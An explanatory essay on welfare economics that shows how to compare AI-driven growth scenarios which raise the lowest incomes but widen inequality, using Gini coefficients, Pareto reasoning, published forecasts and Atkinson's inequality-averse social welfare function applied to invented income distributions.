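# How to rank AI growth scenarios that raise the lowest incomes and widen inequality

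## The choice between a higher floor and a smaller gap

Growth driven by artificial intelligence (AI) could raise the incomes of the poorest people and still leave them much further behind the richest. Whether that would be better than slower growth with a smaller gap is a question in welfare economics, the study of how well a society is doing based on the circumstances of everyone in it. The answer depends partly on facts, such as how much extra money benefits people who already have plenty, and partly on moral judgments, such as whether a gain to a poor person should count for more than an equal gain to a rich one.

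Two imagined societies show the problem. Both have large populations and the same prices. In the flatter society, the poorer half receive $30,000 each per year after taxes and government transfers, and the richer half receive $60,000 each. In the steeper society, the poorer half receive $40,000 each and the richer half $400,000.

The floor is the real income, after taxes and transfers, of a society's poorest group. The steeper society's floor is a third higher than the flatter one's, but the gap between its halves is twelve times as wide, at $360,000 compared with $30,000. Some people think the steeper society is clearly better because both halves have more money there. Others would still vote for the flatter one, and not necessarily out of confusion or envy.

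### Why AI raises the question

Companies that build AI promise abundance. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) lists "universal prosperity" among OpenAI's aims, and *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026) adds that everyone should have the chance of a meaningful share in it. Elon Musk expects a "universal high income", as Kanchwala reported in *'Most Likely Outcome Is An Age Of Abundance'* (2026). None of these promises rules out a wider gap between rich and poor, because a share can be meaningful and still be a tenth of what someone else gets.

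Some economists expect most of the new income to go to owners of capital. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, models an economy in which computers can do all valuable work. Average wages rise, but labor's share of national income falls toward zero and most income goes to whoever owns the computing power. Average wages can rise while the lowest wages fall, so this result does not guarantee a higher floor. Trammell, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, reaches a similar conclusion about ownership and thinks that only heavy, worldwide taxation of capital would prevent extreme inequality.

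The dilemma arises only if enough of the growth reaches the poor to lift them and far more of it reaches the top. Krugman (2026), in *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy*, expects the AI boom to slow wage growth, because data centers absorb investment that would have employed more people elsewhere, and he thinks real wages could even fall. In that case workers at the bottom might get a wider gap without a higher floor. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, mention research pointing to the opposite outcome, in which AI helps less-skilled workers most and growth narrows the gap. In one of their own scenarios, faster productivity growth makes the US economy about 16 percent larger after three decades than it would otherwise be, but all the additional income goes to the top fifth of people, so the gap widens and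 the floor does not rise.

Redistribution could preserve the growth while reducing the inequality. If the steeper society took $50,000 from each person in its richer half and gave it to someone in the poorer half, people in the poorer half would have $90,000 and those in the richer half $350,000, provided that the tax did not shrink the total. Governments have usually had to worry that it would. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, suspects that AI will ease this worry, because growth would become easy and sharing would become the hard part. But he also fears that the economy could get stuck at a "hypergrowth, hyper-inequality setting". Where redistribution is not politically feasible, people have to compare the steeper society as it stands with the flatter one.

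### Describing the gap

A person's absolute position is what their income can buy, and their relative position is how that income compares with other people's. Someone in the poorer half has $10,000 more in the steeper society than in the flatter one, so their absolute position is better. But their income is a tenth of a richer person's, compared with half in the flatter society, so their relative position is much worse.

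In the US, Social Security benefits for people who have already retired rise with prices under current law, while wages can rise faster. Faster growth therefore leaves these retirees with the same purchasing power but further behind workers. As Dynan and colleagues explain, some people would accept this because they think government programs should provide a minimum. Others may agree with them on every figure but treat need as relative, and so would raise the benefits.

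The most common measure of the income gap is the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, where everyone has the same income, to 1, where one person has all of it. Our World in Data's *Measuring inequality* (2023) explains it as the expected gap between the incomes of two randomly chosen people, divided by twice the average income. If two people have $100 between them and one has all of it, the gap is $100 and twice the average is also $100, so the coefficient is 1. If they have $50 each, the gap and the coefficient are both 0.

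In the flatter society, half of all random pairs consist of a poorer and a richer person, so the expected gap is $15,000. Dividing that by twice the average income, $90,000, gives a Gini coefficient of about 0.17. The same calculation for the steeper society divides $180,000 by $440,000 and gives about 0.41, close to Trammell's figure of 0.42 for US incomes before redistribution. He thinks full automation could raise the US figure to around 0.75 even if everyone's wealth had the same make-up, and higher because it does not. The highest figure on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

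The Gini coefficient is a poor guide to which society is better. If every income rose tenfold, it would stay the same, although the poorest people would be ten times richer. It also responds more to changes around the middle of the distribution than at the very top, as Our World in Data points out, and many AI forecasts put the largest gains at the very top.

### Income, well-being and weight

People arguing about inequality often conflate a person's income, the well-being it brings, and the weight society gives that well-being. Suppose a government can give $1,000 either to someone with an income of $40,000 or to someone with an income of $400,000.

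The two gifts are equal in money but probably not in the well-being they bring. If each 1 percent rise in income improves a life by the same amount at every income level, the gift does about ten times as much for the poorer person, because it adds 2.5 percent to their income and only 0.25 percent to the richer person's. This is a claim about how people's lives go, so evidence could show it to be wrong.

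How much weight to give the poorer person's gain is a moral question. Utilitarians count a unit of well-being the same whoever enjoys it, so they value the poorer person's gain at ten times the richer person's. Prioritarians give extra weight to gains in well-being for people who are worse off, so for them the ratio is higher than ten. *Prioritarianism and Climate Change* (Adler and Treich, 2015) compares the two views as guides to climate policy and warns against confusing this extra weight with the rate at which money loses its usefulness. Economists can estimate that rate from the gambles people are willing to take, but such observations can't settle how much extra weight the worse off should get.

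Economists express a preference for equality as a number called inequality aversion, which they apply to either income or well-being. Inequality aversion over income (ε) covers both the falling usefulness of money and any extra moral weight for the poor. Inequality aversion over well-being (α here) covers only the moral weight. (Adler and Treich write γ for this moral parameter and use α for people's aversion to risk in their own consumption.) An analyst who confuses the two, by converting incomes into well-being and then applying a value of ε, counts the falling usefulness of money twice.

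Income is also only one source of well-being. Adler and Treich name health, leisure and social relations among the others, and describe leaving them out as a common simplification that makes models easier to handle. The omission is serious when ranking AI scenarios, because a person who loses a job and receives the whole wage back as a transfer has the same income as before but may well have a worse life.

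### Ranking whole societies

The least controversial rule for comparing societies is the Pareto principle. If at least one person has more well-being in one outcome than in another, and no one has less, the first outcome is better. If three people have incomes of $20,000, $30,000 and $40,000, raising only the highest to $50,000 is a Pareto improvement, provided each person's well-being depends only on their own income. Under the same assumption, the move from the flatter society to the steeper one is also a Pareto improvement if everyone stays in the same half.

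Some people would move from one half to the other. Suppose a translator earns $60,000 in the flatter society but $40,000 in the steeper one, because AI has taken over most translation, while a shareholder goes from $30,000 to $400,000. The translator loses, so the Pareto principle no longer applies directly. Adler and Treich combine it with an impartiality principle called anonymity, under which it doesn't matter who has which income. The new outcome is therefore as good as one in which the translator has $400,000 and the shareholder has $40,000, and in that outcome both have more than in the flatter society.

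Anyone who prefers the more equal society must reject one of the two principles or one of the assumptions behind the example: that well-being depends only on a person's own income, that the higher incomes will last, or that nothing matters except well-being.

The pressure to accept a wider gap disappears if the slower-growing future has the higher floor. Forecasts of abundance usually claim that people will be better off than today, not that they will be better off than in the alternative. Suppose the poorer half of the more equal society receives $42,000 instead of $30,000, and people in both societies would have had only $30,000 without growth. The poor now gain from growth in either society, but they gain more in the more equal one. The rich gain far more in the less equal one, so the Pareto principle can't rank the two.

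A social welfare function ranks whole societies based on everyone's income or well-being. One such function adds up incomes. Taking one person from each half, it ranks the steeper society higher, with a total of $440,000 against $102,000 in the flatter one. Another uses only the lowest income and ranks the flatter society higher, at $42,000 against $40,000. Many others fall between these two, counting everyone but favoring the worse-off to some degree. The choice among them depends largely on how averse to inequality one is.

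### Four reasons for disliking a wider gap

Dynan and colleagues give three reasons why a government might respond to rising inequality with more redistribution: an extra dollar does less for the rich, people care how their consumption compares with other people's, and large fortunes can damage democracy. They also present the opposing view that existing taxes and transfers already do enough, since their purpose is to soften market inequality by a chosen amount, not to reach any particular result. They do not list a fourth reason for redistribution, that inequality may be bad or unfair in itself. People who accept one of these four reasons often accept the others, but the reasons work in different ways.

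The fact that an extra dollar does less for the rich is the easiest reason to accept for preferring a flatter society, but also the most limited. It reduces the value of the extra $340,000 that each person in the richer half receives in the steeper society, but doesn't make that value negative. It is therefore not enough on its own to rank the flatter society first when people at every position are better off in the steeper one. It matters when the poor would do better in the slower future, as with the $42,000 floor, and when the money could have gone to someone who needed it more.

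Concern about relative position can reverse the ranking even where everyone's income rises. If people in the poorer half suffer enough from having a tenth of what others have, the extra $10,000 may not make up for it. Their well-being would then fall, and the Pareto principle, which Adler and Treich define over well-being, would not favor the change. The ranking therefore depends heavily on a factual question, how strongly people react to others' incomes.

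The worry about power is that the higher floor may not last. Part of the poorer half's $40,000 may come from taxes on the richer half, who could use their money to get those taxes repealed. AI developers share some of this worry, and Altman warns of a future in which a handful of companies hold the power. Incomes alone probably understate the danger, because lasting influence comes from owning assets. Trammell puts the US Gini coefficient for wealth at 0.75, far above the one for income, and notes that about a quarter of Americans own nothing or owe more than they own.

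Only some versions of the view that inequality is bad in itself fit inside a social welfare function. Prioritarians accept the Pigou–Dalton principle, which says that moving a unit of well-being from a better-off person to a worse-off one is an improvement if nothing is lost in the transfer, the first person does not end up below the second and no one else is affected. A social welfare function can include this principle, but not an objection to how the gap arose. If two societies have the same distribution of well-being, but the rich earned their money in the first and inherited shares in data centers in the second, a method based only on well-being ranks them as equally good. Many people would say that the second is less fair.

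The reasons also call for different remedies. A larger cash transfer moves money to people who benefit more from it. It does less to improve their relative position if the richest people keep most of their lead, and it does little to reduce the power of the richest if the largest fortunes stay intact.

### The order of work

To judge an AI forecast, an analyst first has to convert it into incomes for each group, after taxes and transfers, and do the same for the slower alternative. A forecast of growth and the capital share (the part of national income that goes to owners of capital) is not enough, because neither figure determines the income of the poorest. The analyst then chooses a social welfare function and its degree of inequality aversion. Trying a range of values for inequality aversion shows whether the ranking depends on that choice.

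The next step is to correct for how income affects well-being, which depends on how quickly extra money becomes less useful, how much people mind the incomes of others, and whether growth can supply more of what people want to buy. Only then is it worth testing whether the floor is secure, by asking who would pay for it and what would stop them from withdrawing the money. The remaining objections, such as the one about inherited shares, concern things that no list of incomes or well-being levels can show.

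## Turning an AI forecast into an income distribution

Few published forecasts of AI's economic effects give incomes at each level, from the poorest people to the richest. Forecasters also tend to leave out the assumptions needed to calculate those incomes, and the ranking of scenarios can depend on any of these assumptions.

### What a scenario has to specify

For each person, the calculation behind the floor is:

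real income = (wages + capital income − taxes + transfers) ÷ price level

Suppose AI takes over part of a clerk's work. Her wage drops from $40,000 to $30,000, her taxes drop from $6,000 to $3,000, and she starts to receive $7,000 in benefits. She still has $34,000 to spend, although a forecast of wages alone would show her losing a quarter of her income. If the things she buys have become 10 percent more expensive, her $34,000 buys only what about $30,900 used to. The price level used to adjust incomes therefore has to reflect what poor people buy, including things like housing that may become more expensive while AI makes other goods cheaper.

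All the incomes must also refer to the same date. If growth lowers the poorest group's income for twenty years and raises it afterward, an analyst who looks only at year thirty will count a gain and miss the earlier losses.

The baseline used for comparison matters just as much. Dynan and colleagues compare their scenarios with projections by the US Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which expects productivity in private business to grow by 1.1 percent a year over the next three decades, with only a small contribution from AI. If AI raises that rate to 1.6 percent and the top fifth get all the additional income, everyone else could still be richer than today, but only because of growth that the CBO already projects.

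### Why wealth shares are not income shares

For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues asked 69 economists, along with AI specialists, skilled forecasters and members of the public, what would happen to the US economy under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. In the rapid case, AI surpasses humans at most mental and physical tasks by 2030, and robots can help in any home or factory. On average, the economists gave this case a 14 percent probability. The survey closed in February 2026, so that figure may be out of date.

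If progress were rapid, the median economist expected GDP to grow by 3.5 percent a year in the late 2040s, compared with 2.5 percent in their overall forecast. By 2050, the accumulated difference would make the economy about 25 percent larger, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the same survey. The economists were very unsure about growth, though, with a typical range of 1 to 7 percent.

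They also expected the labor force participation rate, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, to fall from about 62 percent to 55 percent by 2050. Karger and colleagues attribute about half of that fall, or roughly 10 million jobs, to AI. We can't infer from this what happens to the lowest incomes either, because a shareholder who retires at 45 on her dividends and a driver who has given up looking for work both count as having left the labor force.

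The survey measures inequality by the share of wealth held by the richest tenth of households. Under rapid progress, the median forecast was 75 percent in 2030 and 80 percent in 2050, a level last reached in the United States in 1939. Because these figures describe wealth rather than income, they do not mean that the top tenth will receive 80 percent of all income.

Suppose owners of capital receive 40 percent of national income, and the richest tenth own 80 percent of the capital and earn 30 percent of all wages. The richest tenth then receive 0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × 30 = 50 percent of total income. If the capital share rises to 55 percent, their share rises to about 58 percent. It reaches 80 percent only if wages disappear and every dollar of wealth earns the same return, and even then taxes and transfers could lower it.

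Wealth is an especially poor guide to the bottom of the income distribution. A newly qualified nurse may owe more in student debt than she owns, yet have a comfortable income. An analyst who used wealth in place of income would put her among the poorest people in the country.

### How automation could make income follow wealth

Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel think that wages could shrink so far as a share of income that the two distributions become similar. They start from how labor and capital work together today. Capital means everything productive other than labor, such as tools, buildings and computers. A worker with two hands gets little use from a third hammer, so when the rich accumulate capital faster than the workforce grows, each additional unit earns less. Wages rise, because each worker has more equipment to use. Both effects limit how much the accumulation of capital widens inequality.

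The strength of this effect depends on the elasticity of substitution (σ), which measures how readily firms replace labor with capital when capital gets relatively cheaper. In the standard model with a constant σ, the ratio of capital income to labor income is proportional to

(K/L)^(1 − 1/σ)

where K is the amount of capital and L the amount of labor. Suppose that capital receives 40 percent of income and that the amount of capital per worker doubles. If σ is 0.5, the ratio halves and capital's share falls to 25 percent. If σ is 2, capital's share rises to about 49 percent. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies which found that capital does not easily replace labor, at least in the US. They think this explains why capital's share has stayed between about 20 and 40 percent in rich countries.

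Advanced AI and robots would push σ above 1. If a robot can do whatever a worker can, another robot is useful even with nobody to operate it. The number of robots can then grow without making each one much less valuable, and their owners' share of income approaches 100 percent.

At that point a person's income depends on what they own, so the Gini coefficient for US income would rise at least as high as the one for wealth. It would go higher because people with little wealth tend to have much of it in their homes, and Trammell and Patel expect automation to add little to the value of an ordinary house and far more to the value of company shares. The richest 1 percent of American households own 54 percent of publicly traded shares, and the poorer half own 1 percent. Ownership of private companies, including many AI startups, is even more concentrated.

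They suggest that the income Gini might settle at around 0.95 if everyone then saved the same fraction of their income and earned the same return. In practice the rich save more and have access to better investments, so inequality would keep growing, with no rise in wages to counteract it.

None of these steps makes the poor poorer. Trammell and Patel's definition of full automation allows for very high absolute wages, so their forecast covers inequality but not the level of the lowest incomes. Someone who owned no shares would live on wages and transfers, and they estimate neither.

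The forecast about the gap is also disputed. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht (2026) finds it plausible that capital's share of income will rise, but points out that a rise to 100 percent takes much stronger assumptions. Either machines must replace people perfectly in every task, or capital must grow faster than labor income forever. Capital can do so only if returns stay high enough to reward savers and replace worn-out or obsolete equipment, however much capital already exists. Rapid progress makes existing AI obsolete sooner, which raises the return that investors need. Albrecht thinks capital's share could stop rising at 60 or 70 percent.

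Whether labor's share of income halves or falls toward zero makes a large difference to people who own nothing. If the share halved from 60 to 30 percent while output per worker tripled, the average wage would still rise by 50 percent. If the share fell toward zero, wages would rise only if output per worker grew proportionally faster than the share shrank.

### One country or the world

The analyst also has to decide whose incomes to include. Dynan et al. and Karger et al. consider only the United States. That is sensible for advising the US government on its budget, but too narrow for judging a claim that AI will benefit everyone, because the poorest Americans are far from the poorest people in the world.

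For about the past 75 years, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest. Trammell and Patel explain that these countries have plenty of workers who could produce much more with modern equipment and methods, so they can grow quickly by importing both. If machines can do without workers, this advantage disappears. Investors could build automated factories anywhere, and a country's income per person relative to other countries would stay roughly proportional to the capital it started with. Oil or minerals would help a few countries, but natural resources provide only about 5 percent of world income, and foreigners own many of those in developing countries.

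The income gap between countries can also widen while people in the poorer country get richer. Suppose average income is $80,000 in a rich country and $8,000 in a poor one, and automation triples both, to $240,000 and $24,000. The gap grows from $72,000 to $216,000. But if people in the poor country would have reached $30,000 by catching up in the old way, automation has left them $6,000 worse off on average than they would have been. A ranking limited to the rich country would miss that loss.

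National and global rankings of the same technology can therefore differ. A scenario could raise the lowest incomes in America but reduce them in Bangladesh, and an analyst who recorded only the American figure would call it an improvement for the poor.

### Growth that does not reach the floor

None of the four scenarios that Dynan and colleagues constructed raises both the income floor and the Gini coefficient. In the most favorable one, AI makes the economy about 5 percent larger than the CBO's projection after ten years, 10 percent after twenty and 16 percent after thirty. They assumed that everyone's income would rise by the same proportion so that they could study the effect on the federal budget. The floor therefore rises and the Gini coefficient stays the same.

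The scenario in which the top fifth get all the gains has the same growth. A harsher version adds job losses that affect about 3 million people at any time, more people than lost manufacturing jobs to Chinese competition between 2000 and 2007. In the harshest scenario, productivity grows one percentage point faster than the CBO projects, 6 percent of workers are no longer employed, and the gains go only to owners of capital in the top fifth. Growth is faster in this scenario, but the outcome for people at the bottom is worse unless the government uses some of the gains to help them.

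*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, uses a model of which tasks AI takes over to work out how the gains are distributed. The paper attaches no probabilities to its scenarios. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, GDP is 32 percent higher than it would be without AI, and labor's share of income falls from 60 to 45 percent.

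Total labor income is output multiplied by labor's share, so it rises only if output grows by a larger factor than the share shrinks. In this scenario the two nearly cancel out, and workers together earn just 0.5 percent more than they would without AI. Capital income is 81 percent higher. (The starting point depends on the statistic: Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) gives a record-low labor share of 53 percent for the second quarter of 2026.)

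Wages in cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs) end up 11.5 percent lower than they would be without AI, while wages in all other occupations end up almost 34 percent higher, because output has grown and AI can't do those jobs. Cleaners, kitchen staff and care workers are in the second group, so many people with low wages would earn about a third more, while the income of capital owners would rise by four-fifths.

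This forecast comes as close as any of these to showing the lowest incomes rising while inequality widens, but it doesn't establish that result. Shop assistants and office clerks are in the cognitive group, almost 12 percent of the labor force is unemployed, and people who live on pensions or benefits have no wages to rise. Korinek and colleagues also leave out rapid advances in robotics, which is the main reason they stop at 2030. Capable robots could affect cleaners' wages in the same way that AI affects clerks' wages.

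Wages can also fall while the economy grows. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) divides workers into three groups. Substitutable workers, such as translators and routine coders, do work that AI can do. Complementary workers, such as machine learning engineers, are needed to build AI and can also work elsewhere in the economy. The remaining workers, including doctors and teachers, neither build AI nor compete with it.

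An employer won't pay a translator more than it costs to have AI do the same work, so in this model the wage of substitutable workers equals the price of AI. As AI gets more productive, that price falls, and so do their wages. Complementary workers' wages rise faster than GDP because AI companies compete with other employers to hire them. Doctors' and teachers' wages keep pace with GDP.

The size of the effect depends on the inputs. In Jackson and Kanik's main illustration, the three groups are equally large and equally important in producing ordinary goods. If only complementary workers can build AI, their formulas imply that a fourfold increase in AI productivity, measured from the point where firms first adopt it, raises output by 16 percent and complementary workers' wages by 86 percent, but lowers substitutable workers' wages by 54 percent. Output rises by the same amount in the most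 favorable scenario of Dynan and colleagues, but the result for people whom AI can replace is very different.

Retraining doesn't narrow this wage gap during the transition, although it does move people into the better-paid group. If substitutable workers can also help to build AI, for example by checking its output, their wages start to rise with GDP again once AI has taken over all their old tasks. Otherwise, their wages keep falling. Jackson and Kanik's result is a reason to worry about the lowest incomes, but it doesn't predict them, because many substitutable workers start out well above the bottom and taxes could compensate them.

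Doorley, O'Connor and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and income inequality in Ireland*, calculate incomes after taxes and benefits. In their central scenario, 7 percent of workers lose their jobs, those who keep them earn 2.6 percent more on average, and the return on capital rises by 0.4 percentage points. They apply these changes to survey data on Irish households, then run the results through a model of the country's tax and benefit system, adjusting for household size.

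Average disposable income falls. Before taxes and benefits adjust, the poorest tenth lose about 1 percent and the second-richest tenth about 6 percent. Taxes and benefits then offset almost all of the loss in the poorest fifth and about half of it at the top. The Gini coefficient still rises by between 0.003 and 0.012 in every variant tested, even though this pattern of losses would seem to narrow the gap.

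This happens because people move within the income distribution. When a well-paid accountant loses her job, her loss lowers the average for the rich group she came from, but her new income puts her near the bottom. An analyst who tracks the average loss of each original group will miss the people who have become poor. The Irish results cover only the first year or so and assume that people who lose their jobs do not find others, so they are weak evidence about the long run. In the short run, they show the lowest incomes falling slightly, inequality rising slightly and total income falling.

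The gains from a new technology can take decades to reach workers. During the Industrial Revolution, output per person grew between 1760 and 1840 but real wages barely rose, a pattern known as the Engels pause. Stevenson observes in *What Is There to Fear in a Post AGI World* that the typical person born as the new technology was taking off had stopped working before it brought any gains to people like them. Life expectancy in England and Wales also stagnated until the 1870s, partly because of disease and pollution in the growing cities, so wages alone understate the harm. Living standards eventually rose enormously, so a comparison made in 1900 would have found that the lowest incomes had risen, but one made in 1830 might not have.

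### The case against a wider gap

Other writers reject the forecast of soaring inequality. Atkinson (2026), in *No, AI Will Not Skyrocket Income Inequality*, argues that AI companies will have to compete for customers, which will limit their profits. He expects plumbers, nurses and many others to keep their jobs however good robots become. Where AI does replace people, he thinks prices will fall and customers will spend the savings on other things, which will create new jobs.

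His point about competition doesn't rebut Trammell and Patel's argument, which is about the income of capital as a whole. Even if AI companies compete away their profits, a hotel chain that replaces its staff with robots still earns a return on the robots. His confident claim about physical jobs is also a forecast, and it conflicts with the rapid scenario that Karger and colleagues gave economists.

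Atkinson's argument about well-paid work is stronger. If AI eliminated half the jobs of lawyers and consultants, fewer people would earn very high wages, and everyone else would pay less for advice. *AI Adoption and Inequality* (Rockall, Tavares and Pizzinelli, 2025) also mentions the view that AI could reduce inequality by disrupting mainly high-income jobs. But the Irish simulations show that job losses among the well paid can increase inequality, because some of those workers end up with the lowest incomes. Atkinson also attributes most income inequality to extreme earners such as hedge fund managers, whose position he doesn't expect AI to change.

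So a growth forecast alone is not enough to show that AI will raise the lowest incomes. Anyone making that claim also has to calculate the poorest group's income after taxes and transfers, and show that it would have been lower without AI or with slower growth. Most of the American forecasts don't include that income, and where everyone does gain, as in the most favorable scenario of Dynan and colleagues, the forecasters assumed that result.

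### Four invented distributions

No published forecast gives all the incomes needed to compare raising the lowest incomes with narrowing the gap, so the table uses an invented example. It shows one country today and in three possible futures thirty years from now. Each income column represents a fifth of the population, and everyone within a fifth has the same income. Incomes are in thousands of dollars per person per year, after taxes and transfers, at today's prices.

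| | Poorest fifth | Second fifth | Middle fifth | Fourth fifth | Richest fifth | Mean | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 20 | 40 | 60 | 90 | 190 | 80 | 0.39 |
| Scenario A | 30 | 60 | 90 | 135 | 285 | 120 | 0.39 |
| Scenario B | 35 | 45 | 60 | 90 | 1,000 | 246 | 0.64 |
| Scenario C | 40 | 70 | 100 | 150 | 1,000 | 272 | 0.59 |

For five equal groups in order of income, the Gini coefficient is twice the sum of each income multiplied by its rank, divided by five times the sum of the incomes, minus 6/5. In Scenario B, for example:

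2 × (1×35 + 2×45 + 3×60 + 4×90 + 5×1,000) ÷ (5 × 1,230) − 6/5 ≈ 0.64

This leaves out inequality within each fifth, so a real country with these averages would have a higher Gini coefficient.

The figures are not forecasts, but the growth they require is not far-fetched. Average income would have to grow by about 1.4 percent a year to reach Scenario A, 3.8 percent to reach B and 4.2 percent to reach C. The rates for B and C are a little faster than the GDP growth that the median economist expected under rapid AI progress, but well within the range that the economists considered plausible.

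Scenario A is the slower, more equal future. Every income is 50 percent higher than today, so the Gini coefficient doesn't change, but the income gap between the richest and poorest fifths grows from $170,000 to $255,000.

In Scenario B, most of the gains go to the top, and the income of the poorest fifth rises from $20,000 to $35,000. The middle and fourth fifths have the same income as today, and no group has less than today. Compared with Scenario A, the poorest fifth have $5,000 more, but the three fifths above them, 60 percent of people, have between $15,000 and $45,000 less. Average income is still more than twice as high in B as in A.

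In Scenario C, the richest fifth has the same income as in B, but the other four groups get more of the growth. All five groups have more than in A: $10,000 more for each of the three poorest, $15,000 for the fourth and $715,000 for the richest. If well-being depends only on a person's own income, the Pareto principle and anonymity together rank C above A, however wide the income gap. They can't rank A against B, because that depends on how to weigh a $5,000 gain for the poorest fifth against larger losses for the people just above them.

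## Ranking the scenarios with different degrees of inequality aversion

The poorest and richest fifths do better in Scenario B, and the middle three fifths do better in Scenario A, so the Pareto principle can't rank the two scenarios. Ranking them requires a rule for how much an extra dollar counts at each level of income.

### Atkinson's social welfare function

A standard rule comes from Atkinson (1970), in *On the measurement of inequality*. (This is the British economist Anthony Atkinson, not the author quoted earlier who doubts that AI will widen the income gap.) Under his rule, an extra dollar for someone with income y has a social value of 1/y^ε, where ε is inequality aversion over income. Adding up the value of every dollar that every person has gives:

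social welfare = the sum of y^(1−ε) ÷ (1−ε) over all people

When ε is 1, this expression would divide by zero, so the sum of ln y, the natural logarithm of each income, replaces it.

If ε is 0, a dollar counts the same whoever gets it. If ε is 1, its value is inversely proportional to the recipient's income, so in Scenario B a dollar for someone in the poorest fifth counts about 29 times as much as a dollar for someone in the richest fifth. If ε is 2, the poorer person's dollar counts about 816 times as much.

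Gaspar, Mauro and Poghosyan (2017), in *Lessons from the Old Masters on Assessing Equity and Efficiency*, derive this formula from two assumptions about how to judge a society. The first is that the amount each person's income contributes to the total doesn't depend on what other people have. The second is that multiplying everyone's income by the same number never changes a ranking, so an analyst who works in yen will rank A and B the same way as one who works in dollars.

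The same formula can be applied to well-being, with α in place of ε. Adler and Treich call that version the Atkinson form of prioritarianism. The calculations below apply the formula directly to income.

### Equally distributed equivalent income

The formula's totals are hard to interpret. With incomes in thousands of dollars and ε = 2, Scenario A scores −0.072 and Scenario B scores −0.080. A ranks higher because its score is less negative, but the scores don't show how much better it is.

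Atkinson's solution was to convert each score into an income. The equally distributed equivalent income is the amount which, if everyone had it, would produce the same social welfare as the actual distribution. If there are n people and the equivalent income is e, then:

n × e^(1−ε) ÷ (1−ε) = the sum of y^(1−ε) ÷ (1−ε)

Multiplying both sides by (1−ε), dividing by n and taking the root gives:

e = (the average of y^(1−ε))^(1/(1−ε))

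Gaspar and colleagues illustrate this with two families, one with $5,000 and one with $45,000. If ε is 0.5, the formula averages the square roots of the two incomes, about 70.7 and 212.1, and squares the result, which gives an equivalent income of $20,000. Average income is $25,000, so someone with this degree of inequality aversion would accept a loss of a fifth of all income in return for complete equality. If ε is 2, the equivalent income is $9,000, so someone with that degree of aversion would accept a loss of almost two-thirds.

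Some values of ε turn the equivalent income into a familiar kind of average:

- At ε = 0, it is the ordinary mean, and inequality makes no difference.
- At ε = 1, it is the geometric mean. A 10 percent rise in income counts the same for anyone, rich or poor.
- At ε = 2, it is the harmonic mean: the number of people divided by the sum of 1/y. Low incomes pull it down sharply.
- As ε grows without limit, it approaches the lowest income in the society. The rule then becomes maximin, which ranks societies by their poorest members alone.

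As ε rises, the equivalent income falls slowly toward the lowest income. In Scenario A, where the lowest income is $30,000, the equivalent income is still almost $36,000 at ε = 10.

### Scenario A against Scenario B

The table gives the equivalent incomes for all four distributions, in thousands of dollars. The last column shows whether A or B ranks higher.

| Inequality aversion (ε) | Today | Scenario A | Scenario B | Scenario C | A or B? |
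|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.0 | 120.0 | 246.0 | 272.0 | B |
| 1 | 60.7 | 91.0 | 96.8 | 133.2 | B |
| 2 | 46.3 | 69.4 | 62.8 | 87.8 | A |
| 4 | 32.4 | 48.6 | 49.9 | 63.2 | B |
| Only the poorest count | 20.0 | 30.0 | 35.0 | 40.0 | B |

B ranks higher than A when ε is below about 1.16, A ranks higher from there up to about 3.58, and B ranks higher again above that. Someone who becomes more averse to inequality might therefore switch from the unequal future to the more equal one, then switch back as their aversion increases further.

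This is because different groups' gains and losses determine the ranking at different values of ε. The next table splits the move from A to B into the gain of the poorest fifth, the combined loss of the three middle groups and the gain of the richest fifth. Each row is scaled so that the poorest fifth's gain equals 100.

| ε | Poorest fifth | Three middle groups | Richest fifth | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
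| 0 | +100 | −1,800 | +14,300 | +12,600 |
| 1 | +100 | −713 | +814 | +202 |
| 2 | +100 | −311 | +53 | −158 |
| 4 | +100 | −77 | +0.3 | +23 |

At ε = 0 and ε = 1, B ranks higher because the richest fifth's gain outweighs the middle groups' losses. At ε = 2, the richest fifth's extra $715,000 counts for only about half as much as the poorest fifth's extra $5,000. Both gains together are worth less than what the middle groups lose, so A ranks higher. At ε = 4, the richest fifth's gain hardly counts, but B ranks higher again because the poorest fifth's gain now outweighs the middle groups' losses.

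The two switching points depend on different parts of the distribution. If the richest fifth in B had $2 million each instead of $1 million, the lower switch would move from about 1.16 to about 1.35, and the upper one would hardly move. If B's floor were $40,000 instead of $35,000, the upper switch would fall from about 3.58 to about 2.8. An analyst who leans toward a high value of ε therefore needs a good forecast of the lowest incomes, and errors in the highest incomes matter less.

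High values of ε also make it risky to treat everyone in a fifth as having the same income. Suppose half of B's poorest fifth had $25,000 and the other half $45,000, while everyone in A's poorest fifth had $30,000. The average for B's poorest fifth would still be $35,000, but the poorest people would be worse off in B, and maximin would choose A. Forecasts that report only averages for broad groups can't support a ranking that depends on the very poorest.

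### Measured inequality and social welfare

Scenario B remains the less equal society even at high values of ε. Atkinson's index of inequality is the percentage of total income that could disappear without reducing social welfare if everyone shared the rest equally. At ε = 1, the index is 24 percent for Scenario A and 61 percent for Scenario B, and it is higher for B at every ε above 0.

Creedy (2021), in *Comparing Income Distributions Using Atkinson's Measure of Inequality*, writes equivalent income as average income multiplied by one minus the Atkinson index. The second factor is the share of average income that remains after the deduction for inequality. B's average income is 2.05 times A's, so B ranks higher if its share is more than about 49 percent of A's. B's share is 52 percent of A's at ε = 1, 44 percent at ε = 2, and 50 percent at ε = 4, so B ranks higher at ε = 1 and ε = 4, and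 A ranks higher at ε = 2.

Someone who treats the index as a measure of social welfare could end up opposing an AI policy that raises low incomes. In one of Creedy's examples, eight people have incomes of 5, 10, 20, 50, 100, 300, 500 and 1,000. Raising the third income from 20 to 25 reduces the index at low values of ε but increases it once ε is above about 3.9, because the two poorest people fall further behind the average. Yet nobody loses income, and social welfare rises at every value of ε.

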